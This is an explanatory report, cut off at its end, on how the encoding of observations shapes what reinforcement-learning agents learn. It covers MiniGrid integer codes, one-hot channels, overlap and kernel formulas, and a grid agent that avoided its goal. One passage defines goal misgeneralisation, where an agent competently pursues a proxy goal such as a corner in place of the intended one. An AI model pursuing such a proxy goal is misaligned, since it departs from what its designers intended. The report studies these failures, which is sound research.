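# How state representation shapes the behaviour learned by reinforcement learning agents

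## What is a state representation, and where does it enter reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, a factory schedule) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to use the rewards to adjust its behaviour and increase their total.

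A state representation, or encoding, is the rule that turns a situation in the environment into the agent's input. The agent receives this input at each step, as a list of numbers, an image or a passage of text. In typical applications, a task designer specifies both the reward and the state representation in advance, as Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. Odd behaviour can therefore come from the representation as well as the reward. Two agents with the same reward in the same environment can end up acting differently because they receive different inputs for the same situation.

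### A small world with a goal, a wall and a moving obstacle

Take a room of twelve cells, with the agent (A) in the top left corner, an obstacle (O), a wall (#) and a goal (G):

```
A . O .
. # . .
. . . G
```

The agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. After each move the agent makes, the obstacle moves one cell in a random direction. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, hitting the obstacle earns −1, and every other move earns 0. An episode, or one run from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches the goal or hits the obstacle. This is a simplified version of an environment in MiniGrid, a widely used library of grid worlds. The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page describes the original, in which the agent turns left, turns right or steps forward, and success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so taking more steps reduces the reward.

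The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. Here that means the positions of the agent and the obstacle, since the wall and the goal don't move. If the obstacle patrolled back and forth instead of drifting, the state would also include its direction of travel, which a single snapshot would not show. Similarly, a chess player can't castle once the king has moved, and the board alone may not show whether it has.

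At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may hold less than the state or more than the task needs. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview, notes that theorists often assume the observation is the same as the state, which gives the standard model called a Markov decision process. When the two differ, a common workaround is to give the agent its last few observations together.

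A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from observations. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its fifth move (the shortest route) has a return of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, while one that reaches it on its ninth move has a return of about 0.92. Discounting alone therefore gives the shorter path a higher return. The value function is the agent's estimate of the return it will get from a situation. A cell next to the goal should have a value near 1, even though the agent gets no reward for standing there.

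### Five ways to write the same grid

The designer chooses a function φ that turns the state s into the input x = φ(s). *Yahtzee* (2026), a study of agents learning the dice game, uses this formalisation. The room above could be represented in any of the following ways.

| Encoding | How the obstacle appears | Numbers for the whole room | What it drops | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer codes | a 6 in the third cell | 12 | nothing about type or place | an order among object types |
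| One-hot channels | a 1 in the obstacle channel | 60 | any likeness between types | extra inputs |
| Coordinates | (2, 0) | 8 | whatever the designer leaves off the list | a scale of near and far |
| Pixels | a patch of blue | 2,304 | the category labels | colour, shape, shading |
| Text | "a ball two cells to your right" | depends on the wording | often the exact layout | word choice and word order |

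Integer codes are MiniGrid's default. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* sets empty floor to 1, wall to 2, ball to 6, goal to 8, lava to 9 and the agent to 10. With a ball as the obstacle, the room reads:

```
10 1 6 1
 1 2 1 1
 1 1 1 8
```

The codes lose no information, but because they are numbers, the distances between them imply similarities that nobody intended. The code for lava, which kills the agent, is one unit from the code for the goal, while the code for empty floor is seven units from it.

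One-hot encoding removes the accidental order. Each category gets its own position in a list, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere, so all categories are equally far apart. On a grid, this gives a stack of layers, or channels, one per kind of object. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025), which trains an agent to sequence cars for painting, drops integer colour codes because they imply a ranking of colours that does not exist. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) makes the same argument, but notes that one-hot lists take more space. It adds that Stable Baselines3, a popular training library, converts inputs declared as discrete categories to one-hot by default. MiniGrid's object codes are not converted, because MiniGrid declares its grid as an array of magnitudes from 0 to 255.

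These arguments rest more on principle than on measurement. The paint-shop study simply keeps the one-hot version from then on. The dice study did try plain face values, but they performed poorly and were abandoned early. This evidence is thin but suggestive, because dice faces do have a real order, even though that order isn't the structure that matters most in a game of matching dice.

One-hot encoding also involves choices that can affect learning. MiniGrid represents a wall as the triple [2, 5, 0], for object type, colour and door state. The wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* expands this to twenty numbers per cell: eleven for type, six for colour and three for door state. Since 0 is both the filler value and the code for "open", every wall has a 1 in the channel for open doors. It also matters whether attributes are encoded separately or together.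 *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave MiniGrid agents one position for each combination of object and colour, so the codes for a red door and a blue door had nothing in common. This made it much harder to learn to ignore colour, and the agent treated each maze in isolation. The later paint-shop encoding avoids this problem only because colour is the only attribute it needs to encode.

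Coordinates describe the room in just eight numbers, two for each object, and nearby places get nearby numbers. However, the designer may leave out something the agent needs. The grid world in the Farama Foundation's *Create a Custom Environment* tutorial gives the agent only its own location and the target's. That is enough in an empty room, but in the example room the agent would have no way to avoid the obstacle. A variant uses distances instead of coordinates. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with twelve sensor readings, one for each of three kinds of object in each of four directions. Each reading ranges from 0 at twenty tiles away to 1 on top of the object. These sensors work only in straight lines, so from the top left corner of the example room they would detect the obstacle but miss the goal.

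A worse case is MiniGrid's option of reporting the slope from the agent to the goal. If the goal is three cells right and two down, the slope is 2/3. If the goal is three cells left and two up, the slope is −2/−3, which is also 2/3. This is called aliasing: two states that require opposite moves produce the same number.

Pixels keep everything visible but leave the agent to work out what the objects are. MiniGrid draws each cell as 8 × 8 pixels with three colour values each, or 192 numbers per cell. Pixels also change which colours are similar. In MiniGrid's integer colour codes, green is next to red and blue and three steps from yellow, but in pixel values it is closer to yellow than to red or blue. The extra work of learning from pixels can slow learning. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), agents trained with the common algorithm PPO (explained below) needed less experience when the same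 tile puzzle was given as one-hot lists rather than images. Two other algorithms sometimes did better from images on the smallest puzzle, which the study attributes to possible differences in network design. Echchahed and Castro's *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learning directly from raw pixels as increasingly inefficient as environments grow more complex.

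Text must also be converted to numbers. MiniGrid can supply an instruction such as "avoid the lava and get to the green goal square", and one of its wrappers replaces each word with its position in a fixed vocabulary. "Avoid" becomes 19 and "get" becomes 20, so the integer codes again impose an arbitrary order, here placing two words with nearly opposite meanings next to each other. Language models instead represent words as learned vectors and bring associations from earlier training.

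### Tables and function approximators

Whether any of this matters depends on how the agent stores what it learns. The simplest way is a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. In the example room, the agent and the obstacle can each occupy any of eleven open cells, but not the same one, so there are 110 states. With four actions, the table has 440 entries.

A table uses a state's encoding only as a label. If the codes for wall and goal are swapped everywhere, learning proceeds exactly as before, as long as different states still get different labels. (Aliasing, where different states share a label, hurts a table as much as any other method.) Changing one entry doesn't affect the others. The textbook section *13.9 RL with Generalization* points out that the policy for one state can therefore improve without making the policy for another worse. However, the table holds nothing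 useful about a state the agent has never visited. Tables also grow fast. Adding a second, identical obstacle raises the number of states from 110 to 495, and no table could list every possible camera image.

A function approximator computes its output from the input using a limited set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A linear model multiplies each feature (each number in the encoding) by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the features through several layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step in between. In both, all states share the same weights, so an adjustment made after one experience also changes the outputs for other states, including states the agent has never visited. Improving the output for one state can make the outputs for others worse.

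A function approximator therefore has to generalise. It returns a value for any input, and the encoding determines which inputs it treats as similar. With the integer codes above, a linear model must rate a ball in any given cell between a wall and a goal, because 6 lies between 2 and 8, and no amount of reward can change that. A neural network can learn values that don't follow this order, but it still starts from the same numbers.

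Designers can also exploit this sharing. The same textbook section describes an agent collecting prizes in a grid with monsters, using features such as "this action probably leads into a wall" and "this action leads toward a prize". One weight on the prize feature then applies at every location in the grid. Because the designer has built knowledge of the task into the features, the agent only has to learn how much each one counts.

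### How the two main families of algorithm use the encoding

Value-based methods learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In Q-learning, the standard example, the algorithm computes the target r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′) after each move, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. It then moves Q(φ(s), a) towards that target. If Q is a network, this update changes weights that are shared across observations, so an error can spread from one observation to another. Because the encoding φ is used in both the estimate and the target, such an error can also distort later targets. Murphy warns that Q-learning with an approximator may diverge. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so a small error changes its behaviour only when the top estimates are close.

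Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A network takes φ(s) and returns a probability for each action. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected and lowers the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the common example, keeps training steady by limiting how much any one update gains from moving the probabilities away from their old values. PPO estimates the expected return with a value function, which it trains alongside the policy on the same encoded observations. Changing the action probabilities for one observation can also change them for others. If moving right beside the goal led to more return than expected, moving right can become more likely wherever the network treats the input as similar, even in places where the agent has never tried it.

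### The encoding and the learned representation

The inner layers of a neural network recombine the input features into new quantities, which change during training. These quantities are also a representation, and much of the literature uses the same words for them as for the designer's encoding of the state. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025), for instance, uses "state encoding" to mean a network component that trains jointly with the policy. Echchahed and Castro use the letter φ for such a component, while the dice study uses it for the designer's choice. Here, "encoding" always means the rule the designer fixes before training, and "learned representation" means what forms inside the network.

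This report is mainly about the encoding, which limits what the learned representation can contain. The learned representation can discard or rearrange information from the encoding, but it can recover a distinction the encoding omits only by inferring it from earlier observations. The encoding is also much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can change it and hold everything else fixed, especially in small grids. With a robot's camera or a language model's prompt, the designer chooses less by hand and the network has to work out more, so findings from grids may not apply there.

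### Behaviour beyond the specified reward

Even if the reward is exactly what the designer wanted, the agent may still do things that the reward does not specify. This can happen in three distinct ways.

An agent may act badly even in situations that it meets repeatedly during training and that the reward covers. For example, an agent that receives only the slope of the line to the goal will walk the wrong way from some positions however long it trains, because the slope is the same for two opposite directions.

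An agent may avoid the goal because it is only partly trained. A few early collisions near the right-hand wall could lower its value estimates for a whole region, including the states next to the goal, and the agent would then stay away for a while. Further experience should correct the estimates, provided the agent still enters the region often enough. If training stopped too early, the agent would seem to dislike the goal.

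An agent may also behave oddly in new situations that the training reward did not cover. Suppose the goal is a green square that was in the bottom right corner in every training episode. "Go to the green square" and "go to the corner" then earned identical returns, so if the goal is moved, the reward history gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit its training equally well, including how the state is encoded. An agent that heads efficiently for the empty corner shows goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

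A single recording of an agent avoiding its goal could fit any of these. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know whether the situation occurred in training and whether the behaviour persists after more training.

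## How does learning about one observation change behaviour in another?

When a function approximator learns from one observation, its outputs for other observations change as well. How much the output for another observation changes depends on how similar the two observations are once encoded. A short formula gives the exact size of the change in a linear model, and nearly the same formula approximates it in a neural network.

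### The overlap formula

In symbols, a linear value function is:

v(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. Suppose the agent visits situation s, and the target differs from its estimate by an error δ. The learning rule changes every weight in proportion to its feature:

w ← w + αδφ(s)

Here α is the step size, which sets how far the weights move. A feature that is zero at s leaves its weight alone, and a large feature moves its weight a lot. The value of some other situation s′ is now (w + αδφ(s))·φ(s′), so the difference from before is:

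change in v(s′) = α × δ × φ(s)·φ(s′)

The last factor, φ(s)·φ(s′), is the overlap of the two encodings. If it is zero, the update at s does not change the value of s′. If it is positive, both values move in the same direction, and if it is negative, they move in opposite directions. The reward enters only through δ, which measures whether the outcome was better or worse than expected and is the same for every s′. The encoding therefore determines which other states' values change.

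### A corridor with a trap

An agent moves along a corridor of ten cells, with a trap in cell 5 (reward −1) and a goal in cell 10 (reward 1). An episode can start in any cell and ends at the trap or the goal. All weights start at zero, and the value of the trap or goal cell estimates the reward for entering it. The agent steps into the trap once, so the target is −1, the estimate is 0 and the error δ is −1. The table shows the values after this update under three encodings.

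| Encoding | 3 | 4 | 5 (trap) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ÷ 10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| One-hot cells | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three tilings | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first encoding has a single feature, the position divided by ten, and the step size is 1. The trap's feature is 0.5, so its overlap with itself is 0.25 and its value falls to −0.25. The goal's feature is 1, so its overlap with the trap is 0.5 and its value falls to −0.5. Colliding with the trap has therefore lowered the goal's value twice as much as the trap's. Changing the step size doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both numbers equally.

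The agent has learned only that larger positions are worse, so if it moves to the neighbouring cell with the higher value, it goes left. In cell 6, it compares −0.25 on the left with −0.35 on the right and walks into the trap. It also heads left from cell 8, and from cell 4, on the other side of the trap, going left correctly takes it away. MiniGrid's integer codes work the same way. In any one cell, an update about a wall (2) changes the prediction for a goal (8) four times as much as the prediction for the wall.

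More experience only partly corrects this. If the agent also visits the goal, and learns from the trap and the goal equally often with a shrinking step size, the weight settles at 0.4. The goal is then worth 0.4 and the trap 0.2, although the trap's true value is −1. Both features are positive, so no single weight can give one cell a positive value and the other a negative one. Adding a constant feature of 1 would make the correct values possible, but the first update would still lower the goal's value more than the trap's (−1.5 against −1.25).

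One-hot encoding gives each cell its own feature, so the overlap between different cells is zero. With a step size of 1, the trap's estimated value falls to −1 and no other cell's value changes, just as if the values were stored in a table. The agent then avoids the trap from either side.

Tile coding lies between the two. A tiling divides the corridor into blocks, or tiles, and each tile is a feature that equals 1 when the agent is inside it. This example uses three tilings with tiles three cells wide, each tiling shifted by one cell from the last. Cell 5 lies in the tiles covering cells 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. Its neighbours share two of those tiles, cells two steps away share one, and cells further away share none. With a step size of 1/3, each of the three weights falls by 1/3, which gives the last row of the table. An agent in cell 7 or 8 now moves right, away from the trap, without having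 visited either cell before.

The tile width reflects the designer's guess about how far an update should spread. With six tilings of width six and a step size of 1/6, the same collision would lower the goal's estimated value by 1/6. Wide tiles let the agent apply early experience to many cells, but they also make it harder to learn differences between neighbouring cells that may matter later. In two dimensions, the shape of the tiles matters too, because an update spreads along a row if the tiles are long horizontally and along a column if they are long vertically.

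### Rewriting features without adding information

Two encodings can contain the same information and still have different overlaps. Suppose a designer replaces φ with φ′ = Aφ, where A is a fixed matrix that rescales or mixes the original features. The overlap becomes:

φ′(s)·φ′(s′) = φ(s)ᵀAᵀAφ(s′)

In terms of the original features, the weights now change by αδAᵀAφ(s) instead of αδφ(s), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix AᵀA therefore acts as a set of extra step sizes, which the designer may not know about.

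If A only rotates the features, AᵀA is the identity matrix and learning is unaffected. If A multiplies one feature by 10, AᵀA multiplies that feature's part of the update by 100, because its weight moves ten times as far and is then multiplied by a feature ten times as large. If A includes a feature twice, that feature's part of the update doubles, because two weights now change identically. Neither change alters the environment. Duplicating features can also affect which of two equally rewarded goals an agent pursues. A later section examines this with duplicated channels for a dish.

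Shifting a feature can reverse the effect that learning about one state has on another. If the designer of the corridor subtracts the average position, 5.5, before dividing by ten, the trap's feature becomes −0.05 and the goal's becomes 0.45, so their overlap is negative. The same collision now lowers the trap's estimated value to −0.0025 and raises the goal's to 0.0225. The unshifted feature identifies the agent's position just as exactly, but with it the collision lowers the goal's estimated value.

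As long as A is invertible, a linear model can represent the same values before and after the change. With enough varied data, both versions can reach the same answer, but they learn things in a different order and make different predictions where the data don't determine the answer.

### The same overlap in policies and networks

The formula also applies to policy-gradient methods. In a linear policy, each action has its own weights, which determine its score in every situation, and a higher score means a higher probability. When a basic policy-gradient update changes an action's score in s, the action's score in s′ changes by that amount times (φ(s)·φ(s′)) / (φ(s)·φ(s)).

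For a neural network, gradients replace the features in the formula. The gradient of an output lists how much that output would change if each weight rose slightly. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how far an update on one input moves the output for the other. In a linear model the gradient is φ(s), so the kernel is the overlap described earlier. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived this relation for Q-learning in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. The change in each estimate depends on the product of the kernel, how often each state and action appears in the training data, and the size of the errors. Their equation is exact for linear models and approximate for networks, with a leftover term that grows with the square of the update.

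The state encoding still affects the kernel. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) uses a kernel formula for infinitely wide, fully connected networks whose input vectors all have length one. Under these conditions, the kernel depends on two inputs only through their dot product, which measures how much they overlap. The designer sets this overlap by choosing the encoding, and the network's depth determines how the kernel value varies with it.

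Their formula gives a nonzero kernel between different one-hot inputs, even though the dot product of those inputs is zero. The kernel between any two different cells is about 0.16 with one hidden layer and about 0.23 with two, against 1 for a cell with itself. A network with one-hot inputs therefore doesn't behave like a table. If the corridor agent used such a network, a collision in cell 5 would lower the values of all the other cells slightly and equally, so this first update wouldn't make the agent prefer any of those cells to another.

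### Why networks fit smooth functions first

The kernel also affects which patterns a network learns early. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that training splits into separate patterns of outputs across the inputs, each learned at a speed set by an eigenvalue λ of the kernel. In the simplest case, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is training time. A pattern with a λ one hundredth as large therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn equally well.

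Smooth patterns usually have large values of λ, and patterns that change sharply between nearby inputs have small ones. Networks therefore tend to learn smooth patterns first, which is known as spectral bias. In the corridor, a network that receives the position as a number can quickly learn that values rise from left to right, but it takes longer to learn a narrow dip at cell 5. Whether a pattern is smooth depends on the encoding, because inputs are nearby when their numbers are close. If those numbers are arbitrary codes, the network first fits trends along an arbitrary order.

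Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, tested this on a small artificial problem. The state was a number between 0 and 1, the reward equalled the state, and each of two actions moved the agent according to a random zigzag function. A network with four layers of 400 units fitted the values badly after 400 passes of training. It did just as badly when trained directly on the correct values, so Q-learning did not cause the poor fit. A network with twelve layers did no better. The original network fitted the values well after 2,000 passes, so spectral bias slowed learning in this problem but did not prevent it.

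The values in this problem were jagged even though the reward was a straight line. Each value depends on the best value one step later, so each extra step of lookahead adds the environment's zigzags again. Yang and colleagues found that the values became more jagged as the horizon lengthened and as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99. An agent that plans far ahead may therefore need to distinguish states more finely than its reward suggests.

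Yang and colleagues addressed this by passing the state through sine functions with randomly chosen frequencies before it reached the rest of the network. High frequencies make nearby states look different, so each update spreads less far, as with narrow tiles. With this layer, the network fitted the artificial problem in 400 passes. On some simulated robot tasks, they could also remove the target network, a delayed copy of the network that normally keeps Q-learning stable. In small networks they let training adjust the frequencies, so the sine layer is partly an encoding and partly a learned representation.

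### What convolution assumes about neighbouring cells

Networks for images and grids often use convolution, which makes them treat some observations as similar even when their encodings are not. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three cells by three, across the grid and applies the same weights at every position. This assumes that neighbouring cells should be processed together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

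Suppose the corridor has one channel for the agent and one for the trap, and the trap can move between episodes. "Agent in cell 4, trap in cell 5" and "agent in cell 7, trap in cell 8" share no active inputs, so their overlap in a linear model is zero. A filter two cells wide responds identically to both, because the trap is directly to the agent's right in each case. If the network adds up the filter's responses across the corridor, learning to avoid the trap in the first case carries over to the second. Many networks instead pass the responses to a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position, which weakens the transfer.

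These assumptions can also be wrong. The filter treats two cells on opposite sides of a thin wall as neighbours, even if the walk between them is long. Sharing weights across positions also can't remove a false order among object codes, since the filter still multiplies each code by a weight. If neighbouring entries in the input have no spatial relation, as in a list of unrelated sensor readings, the filter still groups them.

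### Where the linear picture stops being reliable

The overlap formula describes one small update. If the step size is large, the leftover term in the network version can outweigh the rest. Achiam and colleagues list this first among the ways deep Q-learning can fail. When it happens, the overlap measured before an update poorly predicts the update's effect.

The kernel of an ordinary network also changes as the network learns. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the kernel stays constant in reinforcement learning with changing batches of data, but only in the limit of infinite width. Their analysis also assumes a deterministic environment and targets that stay fixed for stretches of training, and they tested it on a deterministic grid. Theory of this kind describes the start of training better than the end, especially for networks that learn new features as they train.

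The learning algorithm can also change the overlap. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measured how updating a network on one state in three Atari games affected its errors on states shortly before and after it. When the network learned from good, fixed targets, its predictions also tended to improve for states up to about ten steps away. When it used the same encoding but learned by Q-learning, whose targets come from the network's own estimates, the benefit was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. Bengio and colleagues suspect that learning from its own shifting estimates pushes the network towards memorising states one by one. In a further test, targets that relied less on the network's estimates made the gradients of neighbouring states more alike, which supports that explanation.

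The AᵀA result also changes under common optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Multiplying a feature by 10 then makes its learning roughly 10 times faster, instead of 100 times. Many training set-ups also rescale inputs automatically, which can cancel or reintroduce a difference in scale.

Measuring the effect of an update is often better than inferring it from gradients. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares errors on stored experience before and after an update. This captures the whole change and takes less computation than comparing gradients. In its experiments, methods that reduced the measured effect limited interference better than a method that worked on gradients.

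### How much sharing is too much?

Sharing between states can harm learning even when the states really are similar. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that a neural network generalises between states without being instructed to, but that learning can become unstable when one state has too much influence on others. The paper adds that linear models can fail in the same way.

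Achiam and colleagues give a condition that guarantees convergence for linear Q-learning. With a discount factor of 0.99 and all states and actions visited equally often, each state-action pair's overlaps with all the others must add up to less than about half a per cent of its overlap with itself. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and hardly any useful encoding satisfies it. In the tile-coded corridor, cell 5's overlaps with other cells add up to 6, while its overlap with itself is 3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't mean that learning will diverge, but larger overlaps with other pairs, relative to a pair's overlap with itself, make divergence a greater risk.

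The danger is greatest for actions that the agent has rarely tried. Updates elsewhere may raise their estimates, and the agent has little direct experience to correct them. Q-learning then uses the inflated estimates in its targets, which raises the estimates for earlier states. Those updates can spread back to the rarely tried actions and raise their estimates further. Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that cancels the side effects of updates within each batch. It required a lot of computation, but it learned stably on standard simulated robot tasks without a target network and scored near or above the best methods of the time. This is good evidence that overlap contributes to the instability.

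If learning about one observation had no effect on the values predicted for others, the agent would in effect be storing a separate value for each state and action in a table. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) points out that in this case, where the kernel is an identity matrix, deep Q-learning reduces to ordinary Q-learning, which converges but is impractical when there are very many states.

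### One-hot codes and ordered codes

The same trade-off applies to a single feature. A one-hot code removes all similarity between values, whether false or real. If a feature takes the values 0 to 19, it makes 4 no closer to 5 than to 19. This suits unrelated symbols, but it discards useful information when the values are distances.

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a cooperative card game. Each of two players holds three cards numbered from 0 to 19, and both hands are visible. One player knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint. The other player must then guess the target. Ma and colleagues trained pairs of agents together. They also matched agents from separate training runs, which had never had the chance to develop a shared code.

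When numbers were encoded as one-hot vectors, agents scored 0.81 out of 1 with their training partners but only 0.36, near chance, with agents they hadn't trained with. Each pair had invented an arbitrary private code. The alternative encoding represented each number as a list of 200 sine and cosine values. The overlap between two numbers then depends only on the difference between them, and generally falls as that difference grows. Unlike the position feature in the corridor, this encoding doesn't give larger numbers larger updates.

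Agents with the sine encoding scored 0.92 with their training partners and fell into two groups. One group sorted both hands in the same order and matched cards by position, so that with hands of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, a hint of 1 meant 2. The other group sorted one hand in reverse. Agents that had not trained together scored 0.92 or 0.93 when paired within a group, but the average across all pairings was 0.52. The encoding made a strategy based on order easy to find, but did not determine whether agents matched the hands in the same order or in reverse. In this game, the encoding affected both the kind of strategy the agents learned and their scores.

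One-hot codes worked better in another version of the game, where each card had one of three numbers and one of three letters, and exact matches were common. One-hot agents with the same network design again split into two groups, and those that matched similar cards scored 0.77 with strangers from their own group. Ma and colleagues suggest that one-hot codes failed with twenty numbers because exact matches were too rare to help. These results all come from one small game, and the comparison of encodings used a single network design.

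More recently, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) compared ways of representing observations for simulated robots in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and first compresses each observation into a set of discrete codes. They wrote these codes as integers (which they call labels), one-hot lists or codebook entries. A codebook entry is a short list of ordered numbers, such as [0.5, −0.5], so it can represent an order in more than one dimension. One code can be higher than another on the first number and lower on the second, which a single integer can't express.

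Agents given labels often learned more slowly than those given the alternatives, and they struggled to make a simulated humanoid walk. Agents given one-hot codes needed about as much experience as those using the codebook on every task except the humanoid one, but each training step took longer. The one-hot version has 7,680 inputs (512 code positions with 15 possible codes each), compared with 1,024 for the codebook.

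In this comparison, only the networks for reward, value and policy received different encodings, while the network that predicts the next state kept the codebook. When Scannell and colleagues changed that network's encoding too, the agent failed to learn the task. The codes are learned summaries of continuous quantities such as joint positions, which have a natural order. The result therefore supports preserving an order that exists in the world, but not imposing one on categories such as wall and goal. An observation that contains both kinds of information can use ordered features for positions and one-hot channels for object types.

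## Why did a grid-world agent avoid the goal it was meant to reach?

Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained small agents on MiniGrid's moving-obstacle task. Early versions avoided the obstacles, as intended, but they also avoided the goal. Bloom blamed the encoding. The network received MiniGrid's integer codes, in which an obstacle (a ball) is 6 and the goal is 8, so the input value for an obstacle was three quarters of the value for the goal. Bloom called this "really dumb" and said he hadn't considered one-hot encoding until well into the analysis.

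The study was Bloom's final project for ARENA, an AI alignment training programme. He wanted to see whether he could work out what each part of such a network does, and the goal avoidance was a side finding. The network is small enough that a person can read its weights directly and trace how the codes lead to the agent's behaviour.

### An agent that takes a target return as input

As in the original MiniGrid environment, the agent turns or steps forward, and it gets more reward for reaching the goal sooner. In Bloom's version, walking into a wall gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, as hitting an obstacle does. The goal is a green square that is always in the same corner.

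Bloom first trained an agent with PPO, which solved the task well. He saved its training episodes, so they included failures as well as successes. Most episodes that ended in neither a collision nor success stopped at 300 steps with a return of 0.

He then trained a second network, called a decision transformer, to imitate the PPO agent from the saved episodes. Each step is labelled with the reward that the PPO agent went on to collect in that episode, and the network learns to predict the agent's action from this label and the observation. After training, the user supplies the label as a target return. A target of 0.9 should make the network act as the PPO agent did in successful episodes, and a target of −1 should make it act as the agent did before a crash.

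The version Bloom analysed has a single layer and chooses each action using only the current observation and the target. He removed several nonlinear steps from the standard design, which let him split each action's score into contributions from different parts of the network. He then tested a range of targets, running 500 episodes at each. The average return matched the target at −1, 0 and close to 1, but not at values in between. With a target of 0.3, for example, the agent tended to score closer to 0.8.

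| Target return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

At targets of −1 and 0, avoiding the goal is correct, because entering it would earn a positive return. Earlier versions of the network, however, accidentally avoided the goal when they should have entered it.

### What the codes do to the square ahead

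The agent sees a 7 × 7 grid of cells, with itself in the middle of the bottom row, facing up. Three integers describe each cell (object type, colour and door state), giving 147 numbers in total. Bloom passed these in unchanged. The task has no doors, so the third integer is always 0, and only two numbers describe the cell directly ahead of the agent.

The network first multiplies each input number by a set of weights. Bloom measured how strongly each weight favours stepping forward over turning right. Scores for left and right mostly rose and fell together, so using left turns instead would have given similar results. For the square ahead, the weight was 0.27 on the object code and −0.742 on the colour code. Multiplying each code by its weight and adding the results gives the square's direct contribution to stepping forward.

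| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to stepping forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

Walls and obstacles carry the same penalty, but this part of the network discourages only walls, because walls are grey and grey has the highest colour code in the task. The colour weight takes 3.71 off a wall's score but only 1.48 off the score of an obstacle, which is a blue ball. The ball's high object code adds 1.62, which cancels the colour term, so an obstacle scores almost the same as empty floor. If the walls were red, which has colour code 0, the same weights would give them a score of 0.54, twice that of empty floor.

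Bloom considers this the direct reason the model avoids walls much more strongly than obstacles. It may also help explain why the agent appears not to walk into walls when its target is −1, even though doing so would earn −1 and a wall is easier to find than a moving ball.

A strong aversion to walls doesn't even require experience of walls. As an illustration (the arithmetic is not Bloom's), suppose that a linear score has one weight a for the object code and one weight b for the colour code, and that the only training examples are an obstacle with a target of −1 and a goal with a target of 1:

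6a + 2b = −1
8a + b = 1

The only solution is a = 0.3 and b = −1.4. With these weights, a wall scores 0.3 × 2 − 1.4 × 5 = −6.4, more than six times the obstacle's score, although the fit didn't include a wall. Separating a blue ball from a green goal requires a positive weight on the object value and a negative weight on the colour value, and a grey wall has a low object value and a high colour value. Bloom's network learned weights with the same signs, but it also had 145 other inputs and plenty of experience near walls, so the illustration shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

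### How learning about obstacles could spread to the goal

The weights in the table come from the final network, in which the goal contributes 1.42 towards stepping forward. They can't by themselves explain why earlier versions avoided the goal. Bloom doesn't report the earlier weights, but the overlap formula shows how the avoidance could have arisen.

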